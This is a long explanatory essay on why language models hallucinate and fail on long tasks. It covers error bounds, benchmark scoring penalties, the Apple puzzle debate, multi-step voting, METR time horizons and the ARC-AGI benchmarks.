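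The theorem doesn't determine what share of questions a system must leave unanswered. The system must miss infinitely many of the sentences that the axioms settle, because a table could supply the missing answers if there were only finitely many. But those sentences can still be a tiny share of what people ask. A system can avoid these omissions if it is allowed to run indefinitely. Imamura describes a program that searches for a proof and a refutation at the same time and answers when it finds either. It is never wrong and eventually answers every sentence that the axioms settle, but it runs forever on sentences they don't settle.

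Some fields have no such trade-off. In principle, a program can correctly answer every question in arithmetic that includes addition but not multiplication, although Xu and colleagues point out that the time it needs can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the question.

In 2024, Bastounis and colleagues gave another argument that AI systems need to be able to abstain. As *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) explains, their theorem is about systems that reason consistently, meaning that if they get a question right, they also get every rewording of it right. Any such system that always answers must hallucinate infinitely often on some kinds of problem, including some in basic arithmetic. Few people would call today's models that consistent, and *The Missing "I Don't Know"* does not apply the theorem to them directly.

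### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues give a statistical account that is more informative about real models. They first consider pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word of existing text, and show that the model will make errors even if that text contains none.

Their first step connects producing true statements with recognizing them. Imagine a quiz in which half of the statements are true ones from the training text and the other half are false ones picked at random. A language model can take this quiz, because it gives every statement a probability. Let |*E*| be the number of plausible false statements and |*V*| the number of valid ones, and mark a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. Then

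(share of the model's output that is false) ≥ 2 × (share of the quiz it gets wrong) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

where δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does.

Suppose that a model does not know a person's birthday and gives each date a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Since 1/365 is below that, the model marks every date as false, including the right one. It therefore misjudges only the true half of the quiz, an error rate of 1/2. No date's probability is above the threshold, so δ is zero. Under the formula, at least 1 − 1/364 of the model's answers must then be false, or 99.725%. A random guess is wrong 364 times out of 365, or 99.726% of the time, so the bound is almost exact in this case.

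Producing true statements is at least as hard as recognizing them. A model makes few spelling errors because spelling follows patterns it can learn, but it can only guess a birthday it has never seen, because birthdays follow no pattern.

The number of facts that a model has never seen seems impossible to count, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate it. Suppose that fact *i* appears with probability *pᵢ* in each of *N* training examples. The expected share of examples whose fact appears exactly once is

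Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)^(*N*−1)

and the expected chance that the next example contains a fact that has not appeared before is

Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)^*N*

If the training text is large and 20% of the birthdays in it appear only once, then roughly 20% of the birthdays that people ask about will be new to the model. According to Kalai and colleagues, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least that share. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because these appear often in the text.

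The exact theorem subtracts a few corrections from this floor. One of them is (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, which is about 12 percentage points when *N* is a million examples and half a point when it is a billion. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is close to the floor, so no proof could raise the floor much under the same assumptions.

One of those assumptions is that the training text contains questions in the same proportions as users ask them. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and expect even more errors when it doesn't hold. The floor also doesn't explain some hallucinations. Books and articles are usually listed in many catalogs and reference lists, so few of them should appear only once in the training text, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a worse way to store titles than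 a database.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Much of the training that models receive after pretraining reduces hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks encourage it, because most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess might earn a point and can't lose one, so always guessing gives a model the best expected score.

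The remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. Suppose that a wrong answer costs *L* points, and that a model thinks its answer is right with probability *p*. It can expect

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

points from answering, and zero from abstaining. Answering pays only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make a model answer only when its confidence is above some threshold *t*, set *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*) and solve for *L*:

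*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

A confidence threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, 75% requires 3 points, and 90% requires 9. Ordinary accuracy scoring has no penalty, so a guess with any chance of being right raises the expected score.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gave credit for admitting uncertainty. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" might score 3 or 4 out of 10 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer with some hallucinations scores 5 or 6.

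The choice of penalty can reverse a ranking. Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 factual questions of a benchmark called SimpleQA:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if a wrong answer costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini is more accurate, although it gave a false answer to more than three-quarters of the questions. Kalai and colleagues then told both models to make their best guess because there was no penalty. GPT-5-mini now scored slightly higher, 21.8% against 20.2%, but its share of wrong answers jumped to 76.7%. The same model can therefore hallucinate a lot or relatively little depending on its instructions. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in every question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it isn't. They concede that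 real users seldom mention a penalty, so a model would still have to judge how much an error matters.

### Why Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable

The same researchers first published this account in 2025, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. OpenAI, where most of them worked, argued in a post with the same title that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. OpenAI does consider perfect accuracy unattainable, since some questions have no answer that anyone could find.

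The floor on errors weakens as δ, the theorem's measure of miscalibration, grows. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but that answer is rare in the training text, so δ is close to 1 and the floor disappears. Pretraining keeps δ small because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities. Later training has other aims and can make δ larger. The floor therefore applies to a pretrained model, and a developer can lower it before release.

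Language models need not hallucinate, because they can abstain, but to abstain at the right times a model must detect when its answer is likely to be wrong. In the Nature article, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple method on four leading models. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, compared the two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. A developer who cared only about accuracy would therefore reject the method, even though it raised the score from 43 to 52 when a wrong answer subtracted as much as a right answer added.

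The remaining 9% are errors that the model made twice in a similar way, so comparing answers couldn't catch them. The models also judged their own confidence poorly and guessed too often, even when the question stated the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the checking method, so they would have done better by never answering. Better benchmarks may lead developers to fix this, but they are not the whole solution, and developers can already penalize wrong answers in their own training.

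### Hallucination with web search

Looking things up should help models with rare facts. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HalluHard* with a benchmark of 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model wrote two follow-ups for each opening question, and the model under test had to cite a source for every factual claim.

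To control costs, the researchers scored 100 conversations in each of the first three fields and took up to five claims from each response. An automated judge looked for the cited source, read the full text if it found one, and counted the claim as a hallucination if the source did not exist or did not support it. In programming, it counted a whole response as a hallucination if the code used a package or function that does not exist.

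On average, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in 60.0% of cases without web search and 30.2% with it. Search cut the rate from 84.0% to 29.6% for research papers, but in programming the rate rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. Search was also much better at preventing invented sources than misreported ones. On research questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with reasoning cited a wrong or nonexistent source for 28.1% of claims without search and 6.4% with it, while the share of claims that the source didn't support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. One model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but wrote that its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper emphasizes that the answers should not change over time.

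These rates are higher than the share of false statements, because a true claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while the two reviewers agreed with each other on 92.5%. The differences between models are probably more reliable than the exact percentages. Without search, OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinated less than its two smaller versions, and GPT-5.2 hallucinated less than GPT-5. This counts against the claim by Mohsin and colleagues that failures grow with capability.

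In the three fields that required citations, errors became more common in later turns. Fan and colleagues think models build on their earlier mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later. In programming, the error rate fell as the questions narrowed from building something to fixing one function.

The results of a separate test of 350 short questions fit the account of facts that appear only once. Some questions were about invented artworks and papers, and others were about real but obscure ones. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and to hallucinate about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves just enough trace in the training data for a model to guess instead of abstaining.

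### Knowing more and hallucinating more

A model can learn more, make fewer errors in total and still have a higher hallucination rate. This happens on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual recall in business, law, health and other fields that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience*. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs it. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the hallucination rate is

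wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

This formula leaves out right answers, so the rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to answer correctly, not how often a user will see a wrong answer. A separate net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which is the same as a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

The published figures are enough to work out the missing ones in this table:

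| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | original | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| GPT-5.5 | original | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |

GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to 37 of every 100 questions, compared with 49 for GPT-5, but its hallucination rate was higher. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. There were 43 such questions in every 100 for GPT-5.5 and 61 for GPT-5, so the rates were about 86% and 80%. Someone who saw only the rates would think OpenAI's newer model was less reliable, even though it gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

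A higher hallucination rate sometimes reflects more guessing. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on the benchmark than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when it was uncertain. A low rate on its own can also mislead. On the original version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined most of the questions.

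Models' net scores have risen quickly. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three leading models scored above zero. Gemini 4 Carbon led the October 2026 version with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. That version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores. These figures don't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

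Developers have reached high scores in different ways. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead at the launch to a low hallucination rate, but by June 2026 it attributed Claude Fable 5's record score to knowledge. Gemini 4 Carbon leads because it declines to answer more often, giving fewer right answers than Fable 5.1 but far fewer wrong ones. Accuracy on this benchmark now makes up 10% of Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models, and avoiding hallucination makes up 5%, according to Raschka in *AA Intelligence Index*. Rewarding both is a small step toward what Kalai and colleagues recommend.

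Which of the two models is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Based on the figures in the table, and assuming neither model changes its behavior, Fable 5.1 scores 68 and Carbon scores 59 if there is no penalty. Carbon scores higher once the penalty is a little more than half a point. At a penalty of 3 points, which suits a user who wants answers only above 75% confidence, Carbon scores about 45 and Fable 5.1 scores 2.

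## Apple's puzzle experiments and errors over many steps

A chatbot can decline a question, but an agent on a long task can't skip the steps it is unsure of, and one wrong step may ruin everything after it. The best-known evidence that language models break down on long tasks is an Apple study from June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave puzzles of increasing size to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer. Once the puzzles passed a certain size, the models' success rates fell to about zero.

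The team used puzzles because scores on mathematics benchmarks had become hard to interpret. On AIME, an American school contest, models did worse on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones, although people did better. The 2024 questions may have leaked into the training data. With a puzzle, researchers can raise the difficulty without changing the rules, and a simulator can check every move.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
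|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row with one gap, by sliding forward or jumping a checker of the other color | (*n* + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river, never leaving an actor with another agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs |
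| Blocks World | Rearrange *n* stacked blocks, moving only the top block of a stack | grows roughly in line with *n* |

Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They analyzed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size, and gave the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

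On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models often found the right solution early and then went on exploring wrong ones. On medium puzzles, the extra working helped the reasoning models do better than the ordinary ones. On large puzzles, both kinds failed completely.

As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models used more thinking tokens, but near the point of collapse they began to use fewer, even though most were well below their token limit. The drop was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude. The team also put a solution method in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. They expected following a method to be much easier than finding one, but the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before.

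This result is less surprising for Tower of Hanoi because the method is in many programming textbooks. The models probably knew it already and had trouble carrying it out. Shojaee and colleagues addressed this by adding Checker Jumping, whose solution is less familiar. But the method they supplied for it is a search that tries legal moves and backs up from dead ends. Working through that search by hand can take many more steps than the solution itself, so this test doesn't show that models fail to follow a simple procedure.

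### Impossible crossings and other objections

The first published comment on the study, dated June 10, was not entirely serious. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) thanks the model Claude Opus for "doing the bulk of the writing" and explains that only the preprint site's rules kept the model from being listed as first author. The corrected version acknowledges a wrong assumption about how the models wrote out their solutions and an inconsistent count of tokens per move. People still treated the comment as the leading defense of the models. Its arguments have to be judged on their merits, and one of them was clearly right.

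That argument was about River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues had included these puzzles and marked the models wrong for failing them. They removed them in a later version of the paper, but replied that the result hardly changed, because the models mostly failed from three pairs onward and made their first illegal move as early as the fourth move.

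Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran the puzzle with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable cases and ten attempts at each. Gemini had little trouble whenever the boat held two people, the size Apple used for three pairs. The early failures are therefore probably specific to the models Apple tested rather than typical of reasoning models in general. Gemini struggled most with five pairs and a three-person boat, a case that very few sequences of moves solve.

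It also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but the number of people is a poor measure of how hard the puzzle is. With four seats, one pair can row the other pairs over one at a time, and since every actor always travels with their own agent, the rule is never broken. The solution repeats the same trip for 197 crossings.

Lawsen's other main objection was that the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long to write. At about ten tokens per move, 12 disks take some 41,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000-token limit, but 13 disks take 82,000. Models sometimes wrote that they would stop to keep the answer short. Shojaee and colleagues then dropped all sizes above 12 disks. They pointed out that the collapse begins at seven or eight disks, and that with eight disks the first wrong move comes around move 40 of 255. Stopping early to save space would explain an unfinished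 list of moves, but not an illegal move.

Two other experiments indicate that running out of output space explains little of the collapse below 13 disks. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, continuing each time from the position it had reached, and it still failed consistently at around eight disks. When two copies of Gemini took turns, they did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without progressing toward the solution. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, left out every puzzle whose solution would not fit in a model's output. Most of the open models they tested could still handle only three to five disks and failed from six upward.

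Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. The models did this very accurately in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen could afford only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. They compared it to a student wanting to use software in an exam on integration. Their reply is fair if the aim is to test how well a model reasons unaided, but a test that forbids programs will understate what the model can do for someone who only needs the solution.

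Another objection was that the failures were due to chance. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so a long answer gives them many opportunities to pick a bad one. Shojaee and colleagues turned the randomness off for DeepSeek-R1, and it collapsed at eight disks. With the randomness on, it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. Random choice of tokens is therefore not the main cause. But a model with no randomness can still get one move in a hundred wrong, so the experiment doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that small errors add up.

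### How small errors compound

If a model makes each move correctly with probability *p*, and every error is independent and final, its chance of making *n* correct moves in a row is

*P* = *p*ⁿ

For Tower of Hanoi this gives:

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
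| 20 | 1,048,575 | practically never | practically never | practically never |

A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has less than a one in 10⁴⁵⁵ chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. To have an even chance, it could make only one error in about 1.5 million moves on average.

The formula produces a drop that closely resembles the collapse Apple reported. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and so roughly squares the chance of success. A model that solves seven disks half of the time would solve eight about 25% of the time, nine 6% and ten 0.4%. Its success rate falls sharply even though its accuracy on each move stays the same. DeepSeek-R1's results fit this pattern. Squaring its 18.2% success rate at eight disks gives about 3% at nine, or less than one expected success in 25 attempts.

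A constant error rate can't explain everything Shojaee and colleagues saw. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve, although the size of the puzzle shouldn't affect the early moves. A constant error rate also doesn't predict that models think less about harder puzzles. But it can make accuracy fall suddenly to zero, so such a fall is weak evidence of a sudden loss of reasoning ability. The paper's suggestion that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning" needs better evidence, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 are evidence against it.

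Yann LeCun uses the same formula to make a much broader claim. He argues that every token a language model writes has some chance of taking it off course, so the chance that an answer stays correct shrinks exponentially with its length. The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that the model can't recover from an error. A reasoning model can detect a mistake and go back, and tools can catch mistakes it misses. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem surely made a great many errors but still produced a correct proof.

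Even when errors can't be corrected, models with lower error rates can do much longer tasks. If the error rate per step is a small *ε*, a model has an even chance of completing about 0.69/*ε* steps, which is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%. LeCun's formula therefore describes how a given model fails as tasks grow, but it doesn't set a fixed limit on how long a task language models can handle.

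### A million steps without an error

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks without a wrong move (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does no extended reasoning, and didn't let it write a program.

They used a separate model call for each of the 1,048,575 moves. Each prompt contained the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which went into the next prompt. Since each call started afresh, the model never had to read through thousands of earlier moves, and the error rate stayed about the same however many disks there were.

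Splitting the task wouldn't have been enough, because errors on a million separate calls compound just as badly. The team therefore asked for each move several times, until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

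Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes (*k* = 3). If the model is right 99.9% of the time, the chance that a wrong move wins the vote is about one in a billion, and the chance of getting through all the moves is about 99.9%. Without voting, the chance of getting through them all would be less than one in 10⁴⁵⁵. With the same accuracy, a task a thousand times longer would need a lead of four votes. The number of votes for each step grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of votes rises only slightly faster than the length of the task.

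The calculation assumes that errors on different attempts are independent, which wasn't quite true. A few positions confused the model much more often than others, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. The team discarded any answer that was over 750 tokens or in the wrong format instead of trying to repair it. This helped mostly by removing cases in which the model made an error twice on the same move.

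Gemini also worked in short stretches but failed at eight disks. With 99.9% accuracy per move, it would have solved eight disks 77% of the time even without voting, so its error rate must have been far higher than 0.1%. One likely reason is that Gemini had to work out what to do next from the middle of the puzzle, while GPT-4.1-mini was given a strategy that determined every move.

The method requires a task that someone can divide into small steps in advance, with a current state that can be described briefly and passed from one step to the next. On each step, the model must give the right answer more often than any wrong one, and a program must be able to tell which answers match so that it can count the votes. If the model reliably makes the same mistake, more votes only confirm it. Tower of Hanoi meets these conditions unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution from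 insight and tested only execution. They also report promising early results with a version that divides up long multiplications by itself. For many valuable tasks, such as choosing what to research, nobody can list the steps until most of the work is done.

### How METR measures longer work

Researchers can measure a puzzle's length in moves, but real work has no such unit. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%.

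METR pays people to attempt its tasks, which are mostly about software, with bonuses for speed or success. According to emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, it sets the length of each task at the geometric mean of the successful people's times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. Models then attempt the same tasks with no time limit. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

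*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the length of the task and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the time horizon.

METR (2026) explains that the horizon is the amount of human labor a model can replace half of the time, and that models usually finish much faster than people do. People often mistake the horizon for how long a model can work alone. The estimate can also depend on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes although it succeeded on almost 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours. It had failed every task of two to four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down. The comparison used only 14 tasks.

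### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that a simple rule could explain why models fail more on longer tasks. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of the task, measured in human time. Its success rate then falls by half over each stretch of length *h*, like a radioactive substance with a half-life:

*P*(success) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

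This is the same compounding formula, with minutes instead of moves, so the other horizons can be calculated from the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 of the 50% horizon, or about a third, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of almost four hours and a 99% horizon of about ten minutes.

METR's 2025 figures are somewhat lower than Ord's rule predicts, which is that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The forum post *tdko's shortform* gives GPT-5's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, where the rule predicts 44 minutes. For o3 they were 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes, where the rule predicts 30. The ratios are 0.18 and 0.22, closer to a fifth than a third. METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve, so the ratio reflects the curve's slope, and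 the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement.

The 80% horizon can be a fifth of the 50% horizon even if the risk within each task is constant, provided some tasks are riskier than others. If half of the tasks had a half-life of one hour and the other half 20 hours, overall success would fall to 80% after 41 minutes, when many of the risky tasks have already failed. It would reach 50% only after 3 hours 14 minutes, a ratio of 0.21, because the safer tasks keep the average up. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. Its analysis implies that METR's horizons are too long because they describe a task of typical difficulty, and that the 80% horizons are too long by a factor of about ten.

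A reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems provides stronger evidence against Ord's rule. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, let the relation between human time and difficulty for AI take whatever shape fitted best. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, although Ord's rule implies that a 30-minute task contains 15 times as much risk as a 2-minute one. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

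In the million-step experiment, GPT-4.1-mini's error rate per move didn't rise with the number of disks, which supports a constant risk in the special case where each call starts afresh. For an agent that works continuously, the risk may rise if its own earlier output confuses it, or fall if it catches its mistakes. Ord's rule is best used as a rough guide to how much shorter tasks must be when people need reliability, and the 2025 figures suggest that the rule is still too generous.

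### Estimates in 2026

Time horizons grew quickly in 2026, and the estimates became much less certain. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The upper bound is so high because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left few failures from which to estimate the limit of its ability. By May, the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos was about 16 hours.

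The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time for horizons in the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied growth over a year from about tenfold to about seventeenfold.

Uncertainty about the human times affects the horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for people who failed, tasks that few people had tried, and tasks whose length METR had to guess because nobody finished them. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.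 At a doubling time of 89 days, that would shift the date when a model reaches a given horizon by only about three and a half months. But the error matters a great deal to somebody deciding whether to trust today's model with a day's work.

Whether that person should trust it also depends on how closely the work resembles METR's tasks. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low standard, that METR publishes no figures for 95% or 99%, and that the tasks cover only software. These are good reasons not to read a 16-hour horizon as the ability to do most things a person can do in 16 hours, but weaker reasons to doubt the progress, because Marcus agrees that the 80% curve has the same general shape at a lower level.

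Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He finds much shorter horizons in that work than on METR's benchmark. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Shorter horizons are unsurprising, since everyday work is messier than a benchmark. The slower growth is more surprising, but the data cover only four months at one company, and employees may give models harder tasks as the models improve, which would hide some of the gains.

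METR has started to test this kind of work itself. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

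Adding long tasks to a benchmark is expensive even when a program can check the answers. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If horizons keep doubling every 89 days, models would go from a 16-hour horizon to a 32-hour one within three months, possibly before the specialists had finished.

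## ARC-AGI, tests built to show what models lack

François Chollet makes his ARC-AGI benchmarks hard for AI by making the tasks unfamiliar rather than long. The tasks are small puzzles and games that ordinary people can solve without special knowledge. Leading models at first scored close to zero on each of the three versions, but by the end of 2026 models had scored above 90% on all of them.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

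In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet set out the idea behind the series, arguing that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Most benchmarks measure skill itself, which a developer can get at almost any one task by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. A Go program that needs millions of practice games can be extremely skilled but, by this definition, not very intelligent.

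His formula measures information by the length of programs, as Kolmogorov complexity does. Without some weights and averaging steps, it is

intelligence = average over tasks of *G* / (*P* + *E*)

where *P* is the relevant knowledge the system starts with, *E* is the relevant information it receives while learning, and *G* is how far the task goes beyond what the training supplied. Suppose that two systems reach the same skill at the same task, both starting with one unit of knowledge. If one needs 9 units of experience and the other needs 99, the faster learner scores ten times as high.

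Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, for the same reason nobody can calculate *K* in Legg and Hutter's definition. The ARC puzzles avoid this problem by keeping *P* and *E* small and roughly equal for everyone. They rely only on knowledge that young children have, such as what an object is and how to count, and each comes with two to six worked examples. A high score indicates efficient learning if the solver hasn't practiced on similar puzzles.

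As in ConceptARC, the solver infers a rule from pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) mentions puzzles in which the rule is to remove everything except the largest shape. In the first example of such a puzzle, a red block of six cells might sit near a blue pair and a single green cell, and only the red block would remain. That fits both "keep the largest shape" and "keep whatever is red". A second example, in which the largest shape is blue and the red one disappears, would rule out the color explanation.

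Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning probably doesn't cover everything people mean by the word. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) makes this objection, while granting that learning efficiently is certainly a sign of intelligence. The definition also doesn't address whether a system sets its own goals.

### Two versions with puzzles

The first version of ARC-AGI was meant to show that models could recall what they had seen but couldn't work out a new rule, and for years it did. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far larger and better model, scored about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, announced that a preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% at about $20 a puzzle. It scored 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, which at the same rate would cost more than $3,000 a puzzle.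 A person can often solve one in a minute or two.

So o3 had the skill, but it was hard to call it efficient. Chollet's formula counts knowledge and experience but not computation, so it ignores the cost of running a system. ARC Prize nevertheless began to report the cost of each result next to its score. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that the costs of systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold.

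The second version came out in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several rules or make a rule depend on context, and Chollet's team chose them to resist systems that solve puzzles by sheer computation. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported that o3 scored 3%. In December, according to ARC Prize, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%, and in November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to an ARC Prize statement quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

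These were the best commercial models, but smaller teams followed within months. ARC Prize runs a yearly contest in which systems must work offline. The winning score was 24% in 2025. In 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% using open-source AI, according to the team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the main prize.

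### A version with games

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 games. At each step the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and a list of permitted actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. Chollet's team wanted to test four abilities that fixed puzzles hardly require: exploring, building a model of how the game works, finding the goal, and planning.

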